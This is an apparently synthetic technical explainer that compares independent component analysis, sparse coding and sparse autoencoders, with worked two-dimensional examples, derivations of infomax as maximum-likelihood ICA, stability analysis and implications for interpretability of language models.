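# When independent component analysis and sparse coding coincide, and what this means for sparse autoencoders

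## What are ICA, sparse coding and sparse autoencoders?

Independent component analysis (ICA), sparse coding and sparse autoencoders are three methods for breaking unlabeled data into simpler parts. Each takes a large collection of vectors, such as the pixel values of small image patches or the activity of the units in one layer of a neural network, and looks for a fixed set of directions whose weighted sums reproduce every vector exactly or approximately. ICA chooses the directions so that the weights are statistically independent. Sparse coding chooses them so that each vector needs only a few directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns a sparse code and computes each vector's weights in one pass. Since 2023, researchers have trained SAEs on the internal activity of language models, hoping that the directions correspond to concepts a person can name.

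ICA and sparse coding are the same estimator when there are as many directions as the data have dimensions, there is no noise, and the weights have a sparse distribution. The SAEs that researchers use on language models usually have far more directions than the data have dimensions, so their relation to ICA is less straightforward.

### The shared model

All three methods rest on one equation:

x = As + noise

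Here x is a single data point, a list of n numbers. The matrix A, called the dictionary, has n rows and m columns, and each column is a dictionary element, one of the directions just mentioned. The list s holds m coefficients, one per element. The noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every dimension. A stays the same for the whole data set, while s changes from one data point to the next. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) used this form of the model for patches of natural images in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*.

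Most of what follows uses a small example with two dimensions and two dictionary elements, a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both elements have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. The coherence of a dictionary is the largest absolute cosine between two different elements, so this dictionary has coherence 0.6. The coefficients are s = (0, 5) and there is no noise, so x = 5a₂ = (3, 4).

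If we know A, we can recover s from x by solving two equations. If we don't, x alone does not determine s, because other dictionaries can produce the same point. With the elements (1, 0) and (0, 1), for instance, the coefficients are 3 and 4. More data points don't help unless we also assume something about s, and the methods differ in what they assume.

### Filters and dictionary elements

A dictionary with m = n is called complete. If its columns are linearly independent, A has an inverse W, and without noise s = Wx. Each coefficient is then the dot product of x with one row of W, and these rows are called filters.

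In the example, the filters are w₁ = (1, −0.75) and w₂ = (0, 1.25). Applied to x = (3, 4), they give the correct coefficients, 0 and 5. Taking dot products of x with the dictionary elements instead gives 3 and 5. The 3 is spurious and comes entirely from the overlap between a₁ and a₂. It equals the coefficient of a₂, which is 5, times the dot product of a₁ and a₂, which is 0.6. The filter w₁ avoids this error because it is perpendicular to a₂, which requires it to point about 37 degrees away from a₁. The filters and dictionary elements are the same only when the columns of A are at right angles and have unit length.

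*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026), a study of ICA on language-model activations, calls these two roles the "reading map" and the "writing map". A row of W measures how active a component is, so it is what someone needs to detect a feature. The corresponding column of A is what gets added to x when that component's coefficient increases by one, so it is needed to insert or remove the feature.

### What ICA assumes and computes

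ICA treats s as random and assumes that its entries are independent, so the value of one coefficient gives no information about the others. Their joint probability density is therefore a product, p(s) = p(s₁)p(s₂)…p(sₘ). The distribution assumed for the coefficients before seeing the data is called the prior, and a prior with this product form is called a factorial prior.

Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) gives the example of a pair of variables that takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with probability 1/4 each. Their correlation is zero, but they are dependent, because whenever one is nonzero the other must be zero. The pair is also sparse, with exactly one variable nonzero each time, so a code can be sparse without its components being independent.

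ICA also needs the coefficients to be non-Gaussian, with at most one exception. Two independent Gaussian variables of equal variance form a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation, so we can't recover the directions of A's columns from it. Non-Gaussian coefficients break this symmetry and make a complete A identifiable, meaning that the distribution of x determines A up to the order, sign and scale of its columns. Those three ambiguities are unavoidable. For example, doubling a₂ and halving its coefficient leaves every x unchanged.

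A common measure of departure from the Gaussian is kurtosis, E[y⁴] − 3(E[y²])² for a variable y with mean zero. It is zero for a Gaussian. At unit variance, it is −1.2 for a uniform distribution and 3 for the Laplacian, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. Distributions with a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian are called super-Gaussian, and the Laplacian is the standard example. ICA and sparse coding overlap when the coefficients are super-Gaussian, because such coefficients are mostly close to zero and occasionally large.

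Most ICA algorithms begin by whitening the data, which means applying a linear transformation that makes the covariance matrix the identity. If the coefficients in the example have unit variance, the covariance of x is AAᵀ, with 1.36 and 0.64 on the diagonal and 0.48 off it. Whitening removes this correlation and puts the transformed dictionary elements at right angles, so the filters and elements become the same vectors. The algorithm then only has to find a rotation, which in two dimensions is one angle instead of the four entries of A.

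Hyvärinen and Oja use the central limit theorem to find the rotation. A mixture of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so they look for the filters with the least Gaussian outputs. One can also find the rotation by minimising the mutual information between the outputs or maximising the likelihood of the data. Each method gives W and A, and coding a new data point takes a single matrix multiplication. Standard ICA has no separate noise term and yields at most n components.

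### What sparse coding assumes and computes

Sparse coding keeps the noise term and allows m to exceed n. A dictionary with more elements than dimensions is called overcomplete, and with such a dictionary x does not determine s, even when A is known. If we add a third element, a₃ = (0, 1), to the example, the point (3, 4) still equals 5a₂, but it also equals 3a₁ + 4a₃ and infinitely many other combinations.

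The prior has to break the tie. Lewicki and Olshausen use a factorial Laplacian prior, in which each coefficient has a density proportional to exp(−θ|sᵢ|). The single most probable set of coefficients given x and A is the MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate, and under this prior it minimises

‖x − As‖² / (2σ²) + θ(|s₁| + … + |sₘ|)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises large coefficients. As the noise shrinks towards zero, the MAP estimate approaches the exact reconstruction whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values. That sum is 5 for s = (0, 5, 0) and 7 for s = (3, 0, 4), so the estimate uses a₂ alone. With appreciable noise, the penalty also shrinks the coefficient of a₂. For example, if θσ² = 0.5, the estimate is (0, 4.5, 0).

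The model is linear, but recovering s from x is not. In the low-noise limit, the code for (3, 0) is (3, 0, 0) and the code for (0, 4) is (0, 0, 4), yet the code for their sum is (0, 5, 0). A fixed matrix of filters would give the sum of the two codes, (3, 0, 4). Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, attribute this effect to the overlap between elements. A sparse code uses only the elements a given input needs, so the response of each depends on which others are available.

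Learning the dictionary means alternating between two steps, finding coefficients for a batch of data and then adjusting A to reduce the reconstruction error. The length of the columns needs some control, since longer columns with smaller coefficients would lower the penalty for nothing. A more principled target is the marginal likelihood,

p(x | A) = ∫ p(x | A, s) p(s) ds,

the probability of x given A after integrating over every possible s, not only the best one. In general the integral has no convenient closed form when the dictionary is overcomplete, and practical methods approximate it or do without it.

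### From vision science to language models

Both methods grew out of attempts to explain what the early visual system does. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) proposed that sensory relays recode their input to reduce its redundancy while losing comparatively little information. Redundancy here is the fraction of a channel's capacity that its messages leave unused. Barlow later developed this idea into a search for feature detectors that are as statistically independent as possible.

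In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a sparse code on natural images. The dictionary elements it learned were localised, oriented and tuned to a particular scale, much like the receptive fields of simple cells in the primary visual cortex. Infomax had come from signal processing a year earlier. In *An Information-Maximization Approach to Blind Separation and Blind Deconvolution*, Bell and Sejnowski (1995) maximised the information passing through a network of nonlinear units, which amounts to maximising the entropy of filter outputs after a squashing function. They used this method to separate mixtures of up to ten speakers. In December 1996, *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* (Olshausen, 1996) gave the sparse-coding algorithm a maximum-likelihood interpretation and showed that it was formally related to Bell and Sejnowski's algorithm.

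Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction. Under this hypothesis, the directions overlap but interfere little because few features are active at once. Activations would then follow x = As + noise, with m greater than n and s sparse. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) both treat finding the features as a sparse dictionary learning problem and use an SAE to solve it.

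In the notation used so far, the SAE of Bricken and colleagues is

s = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = As + b_d

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, Wₑ holds the encoder weights, b_d and bₑ are learned offsets, and the columns of A are the decoder directions. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|s₁| + … + |sₘ|).

Apart from the offsets, this is the MAP objective multiplied by 2σ², with λ in place of 2σ²θ. The difference is that sparse coding finds s by solving an optimisation problem for each x, while the SAE applies one learned function to every x, which is called amortised inference. Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE because it scaled to their 8 billion data points, and because they worried that iterative methods might be too strong and recover features that the language model itself cannot access.

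The shortcut can give wrong coefficients, as the two-element example shows. Cunningham and colleagues tied the encoder to the decoder, so the same vector both detects and defines a feature. On (3, 4), a tied encoder computes 3 and 5 before the offsets are added, and an offset of −3 on the first unit corrects the spurious 3 to 0. But the same offset makes the first unit output 0 on the input (1, 0), where it should output 1. An encoder with its own weights can instead use the filters w₁ and w₂, which are right for all non-negative coefficients. An overcomplete dictionary, however, has no inverse for the encoder to reproduce.

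| | Assumes | Optimises | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | Independent, non-Gaussian coefficients; normally m = n and no noise | Independence or non-Gaussianity of Wx, or the likelihood | Filters W, dictionary A, coefficients Wx |
| Sparse coding | Few or small coefficients; noise; any m | Reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, over A and over s for each x | Dictionary A; coefficients from an optimisation for each x |
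| SAE | As for sparse coding, and that one encoder serves every x | The same kind of loss, over encoder and decoder weights | Encoder and dictionary A; coefficients in one pass |

The dictionaries are large. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 units into anything from 512 to 131,072 features. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same basic equations with m much larger than n, but uses a variant with a different activation function and penalty.

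ICA first appeared in this literature as a baseline. Cunningham and colleagues scored features by asking a language model to describe what activates each one and then to predict its activity from the description. SAE features scored higher than ICA components in the early layers of a small model, but the advantage shrank with depth, and by layer 4 the two were comparable. Liu and Han object that this comparison used an unoptimised implementation of ICA. With a more stable one, they found ICA competitive with public SAEs at predicting the category of a text from a few components. ICA is also of theoretical interest because its solution is unique under certain conditions. If an SAE were effectively an ICA estimator, some of that assurance might apply to it too.

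### Four meanings of "equivalent"

Whether an SAE "is" ICA depends on what the word covers, and at least four different claims go by it.

The weakest theoretical claim is that two methods have the same generative model, meaning that they describe the data as generated by the same equation, with the same prior, noise and number of elements. Lewicki and Olshausen present their framework as a generalisation of ICA that adds noise and allows overcomplete dictionaries, so the two models are the same only when there is no noise and the dictionary is not overcomplete.

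Two methods can share a model but have different objectives, so they score a candidate dictionary differently. Lewicki and Olshausen give Olshausen and Field's original algorithm as an example. It evaluates the distribution of coefficients only at its peak, whereas the marginal likelihood also counts the volume around the peak. The algorithm therefore needs an extra step to keep the dictionary elements at a sensible scale.

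Different objectives can nevertheless have the same optimum, up to the order, sign and scale of the columns. Kurtosis and likelihood are different functions of W, but on plentiful data that follow the ICA model, both have an optimum at the true filters. However, Hyvärinen and Oja warn that maximum likelihood gives completely wrong answers if one assumes the wrong general type of distribution for the coefficients, for instance a peaked one when the true one is flat. Even when two objectives share an optimum, an algorithm may stop somewhere else.

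Finally, two methods may find similar features in practice, which experiments can test. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, obtained dictionary elements much like Olshausen and Field's once they ran infomax on the same preprocessed images. They suggested that both methods reach perhaps the sparsest possible outputs by different means. The match is looser for language models. Liu and Han compared each ICA component with the closest decoder direction in a public SAE for the same layer. Most components had a moderately close neighbour, and in the examples they list for GPT-2 Small the cosines run from 0.10 to 0.75. The best match among 30,000 random directions in that model's 768 dimensions would be about 0.15. The typical overlap is therefore above chance but far from one-to-one, and some components have no SAE counterpart.

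## Why is infomax a maximum-likelihood method with a sparse prior?

Bell and Sejnowski wanted a network of nonlinear units to pass on as much information as possible, and were not trying to fit a probability model. They wrote in the abstract of their 1995 paper that the algorithm assumes no knowledge of the input distributions. But the algorithm turned out to be maximum-likelihood ICA with one particular prior, which the squashing function determines.

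### The likelihood of a complete, noiseless model

In general the marginal likelihood p(x | A) is an integral over all possible coefficients. With m = n and no noise, only one set of coefficients can produce x, namely Wx with W = A⁻¹. The integral then reduces to the prior density at that point, multiplied by a factor for the way A stretches or compresses space:

p(x | A) = |det W| p(Wx)

In the two-element example, A maps a unit square of coefficient values onto a parallelogram with sides a₁ and a₂. Its area is det A = 0.8. The same probability now occupies 0.8 of the area, so the density rises by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25, which is det W. With a factorial prior, taking logarithms gives the ICA log-likelihood of one data point:

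log p(x | A) = log|det W| + log p₁(w₁·x) + … + log pₙ(wₙ·x)

Maximum-likelihood ICA looks for the W that maximizes the average of this quantity over the data. Lee, Girolami and Sejnowski (1999), in *Independent Component Analysis Using an Extended Infomax Algorithm*, trace the approach to work by Gaeta and Lacoume in 1990 and by Pham and Garat.

Suppose each coefficient has the Laplacian density ½exp(−|s|). For x = (3, 4), the true filters give coefficients 0 and 5 and a log-likelihood of 0.22 − 1.39 − 5 = −6.16. Filters along the coordinate axes give coefficients 3 and 4, a determinant of 1, and a lower log-likelihood of −8.39. For x = (0, 4), however, the true filters give −3 and 5, and the axis filters have the higher log-likelihood. Such points are rare if the data come from a₁ and a₂, so the true filters have the higher log-likelihood on average.

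### Output entropy equals log-likelihood plus a constant

Infomax computes the filter outputs uᵢ = wᵢ·x and passes each through a squashing function g that rises from 0 to 1, giving yᵢ = g(uᵢ). It then adjusts the filters W to maximise the entropy H(y) = −E[log p(y)]. Any noise added to the outputs has a fixed entropy, so as that noise becomes very small, maximising H(y) also maximises the information y carries about x. With a single filter, the outputs bunch around 0.5 if the filter's norm is too small and pile up near 0 and 1 if it is too large. Entropy is highest when the outputs spread evenly between 0 and 1.

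Since y is an invertible function of x, the change of variables used above applies again. The matrix of derivatives of y with respect to x has determinant det W times the product of the slopes g′(uᵢ), so

log p(y) = log p(x) − log|det W| − Σ log g′(wᵢ·x),

where p(x) is the true density of the data. Averaging over the data and reversing the signs gives

H(y) = H(x) + E[log|det W| + Σ log g′(wᵢ·x)].

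The expression in square brackets is the ICA log-likelihood with g′ as the prior density of every coefficient. The function g′ is a valid density because g rises from 0 to 1, so g′ is never negative and integrates to one. This makes g the prior's cumulative distribution function. H(x) does not depend on W, so output entropy and expected log-likelihood differ by a constant and have the same gradient and optima.

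Pearlmutter and Parra, in *A Context-Sensitive Generalization of ICA* (1996), derived the infomax rule by maximum likelihood. They fitted a density model to the data and found that the updates matched those of infomax. Jean-François Cardoso and David MacKay each also established the equivalence. Pearlmutter and Parra point out that the algorithm never uses the output of the squashing function, only the density g′ and its derivative.

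The expected log-likelihood equals −H(x) minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true density of x to the model's density. This divergence measures the mismatch between the two densities and is zero only when they agree. By the identity, H(y) is the negative of this divergence. So H(y) is at most zero, and it reaches zero only if the model's density is exactly right, in which case the outputs are spread evenly over the unit cube.

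### The prior that a logistic squashing function implies

Bell and Sejnowski's usual choice of g was the logistic function, g(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). Its slope is 1/(4 cosh²(u/2)), where cosh(v) = (eᵛ + e⁻ᵛ)/2, so the negative log density of the implied prior is

−log g′(u) = 2 log cosh(u/2) + log 4.

The negative log of the logistic prior acts as a penalty on each coefficient u. Near zero the penalty grows like u²/4, and far from zero it grows like |u|, as the Laplacian penalty does. Moving a coefficient from 0 to 1 adds 0.24 to the penalty, while moving it from 9 to 10 adds almost exactly 1. Under a Gaussian prior of the same variance, the step from 9 to 10 would add 2.9. The logistic prior therefore penalizes an occasional large coefficient much less than the Gaussian does, which makes it super-Gaussian.

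This prior is only mildly sparse, though. At unit variance its kurtosis is 1.2, against 3 for the Laplacian, and its density at zero is 0.45, compared with 0.40 for a Gaussian and 0.71 for a Laplacian. The slope of the logistic penalty also vanishes at zero, so it barely pushes small coefficients toward zero, whereas the Laplacian penalty keeps the same slope all the way to zero. Some implementations use tanh in place of the logistic function, which implies the same prior with u measured in different units. The change of units doesn't matter because ICA cannot determine the scale of the coefficients.

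### The learning rule and the work of the determinant

To climb the likelihood we need its gradient with respect to W. Write φ(u) for the negative derivative of the log prior, applied to each output separately. For the logistic prior φ(u) = tanh(u/2), which is the same as 2g(u) − 1. The gradient for one data point gives the update

ΔW ∝ (Wᵀ)⁻¹ − φ(u)xᵀ.

The term φ(u)xᵀ comes from the prior. It shortens each filter in proportion to the outputs the filter produces. On its own, it would shrink W to zero, where every coefficient is zero and the prior density is highest. The term (Wᵀ)⁻¹ comes from log|det W| and prevents this. Its rows are the columns of W⁻¹, which are the current estimates of the dictionary elements. In each update, this term pushes filter wᵢ in the direction of element aᵢ, which is perpendicular to all the other filters.

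The log |det W| term keeps the filters long enough and distinct. |det W| is the volume of the box that the filters span, which falls to zero as two filters line up. In the example, the filters w₁ = (1, −0.75) and w₂ = (0, 1.25) span an area of 1.25. If w₂ turned towards w₁, the area would approach zero and its logarithm would fall without limit, so two filters can never converge on the same feature. The sparse coding objective has no determinant, so the reconstruction error has to serve this purpose instead. The determinant also exists only for a square W, so this likelihood does not carry over directly to the case with more filters than input dimensions (m > n).

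Computing a matrix inverse at every step is slow, and the plain gradient also makes poor progress when the dictionary elements overlap heavily or differ greatly in length. Amari, Cichocki and Yang, in *A New Learning Algorithm for Blind Signal Separation*, introduced a remedy now known as the natural gradient. Multiplying the update on the right by WᵀW gives

ΔW ∝ (I − φ(u)uᵀ)W.

Because WᵀW is positive definite, a small enough step still increases the objective. The update no longer contains an inverse. Let C = WA be the combined effect of mixing and unmixing, so that u = Cs. Multiplying both sides of the update on the right by A gives ΔC ∝ (I − φ(Cs)(Cs)ᵀ)C, which does not depend on A. Given the same starting C, the algorithm therefore takes the same path whether the dictionary elements are at right angles or almost parallel. Cardoso and Laheld, who developed the same idea as the "relative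 gradient", called this property equivariance. Bell and Sejnowski found that the new rule converged several orders of magnitude faster than the old one on unwhitened data.

Learning can stop when the average natural-gradient update is zero, which happens when E[φ(uᵢ)uⱼ] equals 1 for i = j and 0 for i ≠ j. The conditions with i = j fix the length of each filter, and the conditions with i ≠ j require every output to be uncorrelated with a nonlinear function of every other output.

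### What happens when the assumed prior is wrong

Real coefficients rarely follow a logistic distribution, so the assumed prior is usually wrong. Suppose W holds the true filters, so that the outputs are independent, and suppose the outputs have mean zero. Then for i ≠ j, E[φ(uᵢ)uⱼ] = E[φ(uᵢ)]E[uⱼ] = 0, whatever φ is. The true filters, suitably rescaled, therefore satisfy the stopping conditions under any smooth prior. With the wrong prior, however, they may not maximize the likelihood, even locally.

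To test for this, take two independent outputs with the same distribution and rotate them by a small angle ε. A rotation leaves the determinant alone, so only the prior terms change. To second order, the average log-likelihood changes by −ε²κ, where

κ = E[φ′(u)]E[u²] − E[φ(u)u].

If κ is positive, any small rotation away from the true filters lowers the likelihood, so the algorithm returns to them, but if κ is negative, even the slightest disturbance makes it move away from them. Lee and colleagues use κ > 0 for every output as a sufficient condition for local stability.

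We can check this by hand for the Laplacian prior. Its φ is the sign of u, and φ′ is zero except for a spike of area 2 at the origin, so κ = 2p(0)E[u²] − E|u|, where p is the true density of the coefficients. The stopping conditions set the scale at E|u| = 1. At this scale, Laplacian coefficients have p(0) = 1/2 and E[u²] = 2, so κ = 1. Uniform coefficients range from −2 to 2, which gives p(0) = 1/4, E[u²] = 4/3 and κ = −1/3. The corresponding values for the logistic prior come from numerical integration.

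| True distribution of the coefficients | κ with a logistic prior | κ with a Laplacian prior |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 0.27 | 1 |
| Logistic | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform | −0.15 | −0.33 |

The signs in the two columns agree, and when all the coefficients have the same distribution, the sign of κ alone determines whether the true filters are locally stable. A roughly correct super-Gaussian prior is therefore often enough, because an error in its shape changes the size of κ but usually not its sign. Under the logistic prior, Laplacian coefficients even have a larger κ than logistic coefficients do. Gaussian coefficients give κ = 0 under any prior, since no method can find their rotation. A Gaussian prior, whose φ is proportional to u, gives κ = 0 for every source, so it cannot separate them.

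This matches what people saw in practice. In 1997 Bell and Sejnowski wrote that a mismatch may cause the infomax solution to deviate from an ICA solution. For super-Gaussian components, however, they had repeatedly found ICA solutions, where these existed, with logistic or tanh functions, and they said the conditions for failure needed to be better understood. Local stability analysis provides only part of that understanding, because it covers starting points close to the true filters. Pearlmutter and Parra mention speculation that ICA can separate any mixture of high-kurtosis sources, but say that no proof existed. With limited data, a poor prior also reduces accuracy even when κ is positive, and Lee and colleagues left open how robust their rule is in that situation.

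Infomax with a sparse prior can fail to recover sub-Gaussian coefficients, which have a flatter distribution and lighter tails than a Gaussian. Pearlmutter and Parra mixed two uniform sources and found that conventional ICA returned them rotated by 45 degrees. A Laplacian prior assigns higher likelihood to outputs with a smaller average absolute value. At unit variance, this average is 0.866 for a uniform variable. After a 45-degree rotation, each output is a scaled sum or difference of two uniform variables, with a triangular distribution and an average absolute value of 0.816. The Laplacian prior therefore favors the rotated outputs over the true sources, as does a logistic prior. For two Laplacian sources, the same rotation raises the average from 0.707 to 0.75, so the Laplacian prior favors the true sources.

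The rotated outputs are not independent, since one can reach its largest value only when the other is zero. A common informal account of infomax is that maximum output entropy forces the outputs to be independent, and this case contradicts it. The joint entropy is the sum of the separate entropies minus the mutual information between the outputs:

H(y) = H(y₁) + … + H(yₙ) − I(y₁, …, yₙ)

If g matches the cumulative distribution of the true coefficients, the true filters both maximise the separate entropies and reduce the mutual information to zero. Otherwise, the algorithm can leave the outputs somewhat dependent if that spreads them more evenly after squashing.

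Amari, Chen and Cichocki (1997), in *Stability Analysis of Learning Algorithms for Blind Source Separation*, gave a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. For an increasing φ, and with the outputs scaled as in the table, the condition is (1 + κᵢ)(1 + κⱼ) > 1 for every pair of outputs. One source of the wrong type can therefore be recovered alongside a strongly super-Gaussian one. With the logistic prior, the product is just above 1 for a Laplacian and a uniform source. It is 0.72 for two uniform sources and 0.93 for a logistic and a uniform source, so a uniform source can also prevent the recovery of a weakly super-Gaussian one.

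### Extended infomax

Lee and colleagues responded by giving the algorithm two priors and letting the data choose between them for each output. The super-Gaussian option is a Gaussian density multiplied by a factor that sharpens its peak, with φ(u) = u + tanh(u). The sub-Gaussian option is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with unit variance, centred at −1 and +1, and it has φ(u) = u − tanh(u). The two differ only in the sign of the tanh, so the natural-gradient rule becomes

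ΔW ∝ (I − K tanh(u)uᵀ − uuᵀ)W,

where K is a diagonal matrix with an entry kᵢ of +1 for each output treated as super-Gaussian and −1 for each output treated as sub-Gaussian.

The stability condition sets the switch. The linear part of φ contributes nothing to κ, which leaves

κᵢ = kᵢ(E[sech²(uᵢ)]E[uᵢ²] − E[tanh(uᵢ)uᵢ]),

where sech is 1/cosh. During learning the algorithm estimates the expression in brackets from the current outputs and gives kᵢ the same sign. At the true filters κᵢ is then positive unless the expression happens to be zero, as it is for a Gaussian. Girolami had earlier used the sign of the kurtosis for this purpose. Lee and colleagues preferred the stability criterion because "super-Gaussian" and "sub-Gaussian" have no general definition, and what matters for learning is whether the separating solution is stable.

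Lee and colleagues first mixed ten soundtracks, all of them super-Gaussian, and both the original and the extended rule converged. Their harder test used 20 sources: ten soundtracks, six speech and sound recordings from Bell and Sejnowski's work, three channels of uniform noise and one of Gaussian noise. The kurtosis of the sources ranged from about −1.2 for the uniform noise to 10.9 for one of the speech recordings. Each algorithm had to recover the sources from 20 mixtures whose distributions were all close to Gaussian.

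The original infomax extracted 14 sources and left six mixed: the three uniform sources, the Gaussian source and two pieces of music with low kurtosis (0.79 and 0.46). The outputs matched to the uniform sources had a kurtosis of about −0.2, much closer to Gaussian than the sources themselves, as expected of mixtures. The failure to separate the two pieces of music is consistent with the pairwise condition, under which a sub-Gaussian source can prevent the separation of a weakly super-Gaussian one. Low kurtosis alone does not explain this failure, because the original infomax recovered another piece of music with a kurtosis of 0.57.

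Extended infomax separated all 20 sources. Signal-to-noise ratios ranged from 24.9 for the Gaussian source to 67.7 for one of the uniform sources. It could recover the Gaussian source because there was only one, and ICA allows at most one.

Sub-Gaussian sources also occur in real recordings. Lee and colleagues applied the original and extended infomax algorithms to ten seconds of brain activity recorded from 14 scalp electrodes. Every channel contained 60 Hz interference from the mains supply. This interference is sub-Gaussian because a steady oscillation spends much of its time near its extremes. The original algorithm could not concentrate it in one component, while the extended version put most of it into a single sub-Gaussian component.

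Pearlmutter and Parra had chosen a more flexible remedy, which the likelihood view made possible. If the squashing function represents a prior, it need not be fixed or ignore time. Their contextual ICA models each source as a mixture of logistic densities whose centres depend on the source's recent values, and it separated the two uniform sources that conventional ICA had rotated. They also distorted ten sound recordings so that each had a Gaussian histogram, which removes the non-Gaussianity that ordinary ICA relies on. Using one previous time step cut the unmixing error from 0.476 to 0.057, and using two cut it to 0.015. However, Lee and colleagues report that contextual ICA can fail on brain recordings, and they suspect that recordings of around 600 time points are too short to estimate the densities reliably.

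Both remedies move ICA away from sparsity. An output with kᵢ = −1 has a flat-topped prior that does not favor coefficients near zero, and its learned filter is not a sparse feature. Extended infomax is still maximum-likelihood ICA, but only its super-Gaussian setting has a counterpart in sparse coding.

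## When does sparse coding give the same answer as ICA?

Infomax with a super-Gaussian prior and sparse coding both favour dictionaries whose coefficients are mostly close to zero. If the dictionary A is square and there is no noise, their objectives differ only in that the ICA likelihood includes a log|det A| term. This term has no effect when the dictionary elements are at right angles. When they are not, sparse coding tends to learn elements that are further apart than the true ones, unless the coefficients are exactly zero often enough to prevent this.

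### The Olshausen–Field objective

For each image patch x, Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, minimised a cost of the form

‖x − As‖² + λ(S(s₁) + … + S(sₘ)).

The function S gives each coefficient's contribution to the penalty, and λ sets the weight of sparsity against accuracy. Setting S to |s|, log(1 + s²) or −exp(−s²) gave qualitatively similar dictionaries. For vectors of the same length, all three give a lower penalty when one coefficient is large and the rest are zero than when several are nonzero. For example, the coefficient vectors (5, 0) and (3.54, 3.54) have the same length, but their absolute values sum to 5 and 7.07.

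Learning alternates between two steps. The first holds A fixed and finds the coefficients of each patch by letting every sᵢ change at the rate

aᵢ·x − Σⱼ (aᵢ·aⱼ)sⱼ − (λ/2)S′(sᵢ)

until it settles. In the running two-element example, with x = (3, 4), the first term is 3 for a₁ and 5 for a₂. The second term subtracts what the active elements already explain. If λ is very small, the coefficients settle at about (0, 5), because the 3 that reaches a₁ is cancelled by 0.6 × 5. The overlap term does the work that the filter w₁ does in ICA.

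The second step holds the coefficients fixed and changes the dictionary by

ΔA ∝ (x − As)sᵀ,

averaged over many patches. Each element moves towards the part of the image that the current code fails to explain, in proportion to its own coefficient. Olshausen and Field trained 192 elements on patches of 16 × 16 pixels, updating the dictionary after every 100 patches, and it stabilised after about 400,000. The learned coefficients had a kurtosis of 20. A random dictionary already gave 7.0, because the penalty makes coefficients sparse whatever the dictionary is. High kurtosis in the codes is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary is correct.

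Olshausen and Field mention in a figure caption that the penalty can be read as the negative logarithm of a factorial prior, and Olshausen developed this reading later that year. If each coefficient has a prior density proportional to exp(−θS(s)) and λ = 2σ²θ, the first step computes the MAP estimate. Choosing S(s) = |s| gives the Laplacian prior, and S(s) = log(1 + s²) gives a Cauchy prior when θ = 1. The third choice, S(s) = −exp(−s²), does not correspond to a proper prior, because exp(−θS(s)) levels off at a positive value for large |s| and its integral is therefore infinite.

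### Why the elements need a fixed length

The objective as written has no minimum over dictionaries, because lengthening the elements and shrinking their coefficients to match lowers the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction. A dictionary with long enough elements can bring both the reconstruction error and the penalty as close to zero as one likes.

The learning rule moves in this direction at every step. With S(s) = |s|, the MAP estimate leaves part of the signal unexplained, and aᵢ·(x − As) = (λ/2) sign(sᵢ) for each active element. In the example with θσ² = 0.5, so that λ = 1, the code for (3, 4) is (0, 4.5) and the residual is 0.5a₂. The update then adds 0.5 × 4.5 × a₂ = 2.25a₂, multiplied by the learning rate, to a₂. In general, a small update increases an element's squared length in proportion to λ|sᵢ|, so it never shortens the element.

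Olshausen and Field prevented this growth by adjusting the length of each element during training so that all coefficients kept equal variance. Theoretical work usually fixes the lengths directly. Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, limit each element to a length of at most 1 and note that every element of the best dictionary has length exactly 1.

ICA needs neither device, because the determinant keeps its filters from shrinking, which keeps its elements from growing. With a Laplacian prior, the fitted elements have lengths that make the average absolute value of each coefficient 1/θ.

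### The noise-free limit and the missing determinant

Take m = n and let σ² shrink towards zero. The product p(x | A, s)p(s) inside the marginal likelihood then becomes a narrow peak around s = A⁻¹x. The integral over such a peak is its height times its volume. The height is (2πσ²)^(−n/2) p(A⁻¹x), and the volume is (2πσ²)^(n/2)/|det A|. The powers of σ cancel, leaving

p(x | A) = p(A⁻¹x)/|det A|,

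which is the ICA likelihood. With a Laplacian prior, its negative logarithm is θΣ|wᵢ·x| + log|det A|, plus a constant.

Sparse coding uses the height of the peak and ignores its volume. Once the reconstruction error is zero, the objective reduces to λΣ|wᵢ·x|, with no determinant. The volume matters because overlapping elements make the peak wider. If two elements are almost parallel, one coefficient can rise while the other falls with little effect on x, so many different codes fit the data almost equally well.

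The learning rules differ in the same way. Let φ again be the negative derivative of the log prior. For a smooth prior, the MAP estimate satisfies Aᵀ(x − As) = σ²φ(s), so for a square A the Olshausen–Field update (x − As)sᵀ equals σ²A⁻ᵀφ(s)sᵀ, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. The gradient of the ICA log-likelihood with respect to A is

A⁻ᵀφ(s)sᵀ − A⁻ᵀ.

The Olshausen–Field rule is the first of these terms, up to a factor of σ² that the learning rate can absorb. The second term comes from the determinant. Lewicki and Olshausen restored this term by approximating the volume of the peak, and their rule no longer required adjusting the elements' lengths separately.

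Lewicki and Sejnowski (1997), in *Learning nonlinear overcomplete representations for efficient coding*, reached ICA from the same direction. Their rule includes the volume, and for a square dictionary with low noise it takes the form

ΔA ∝ A(φ(s)sᵀ − I).

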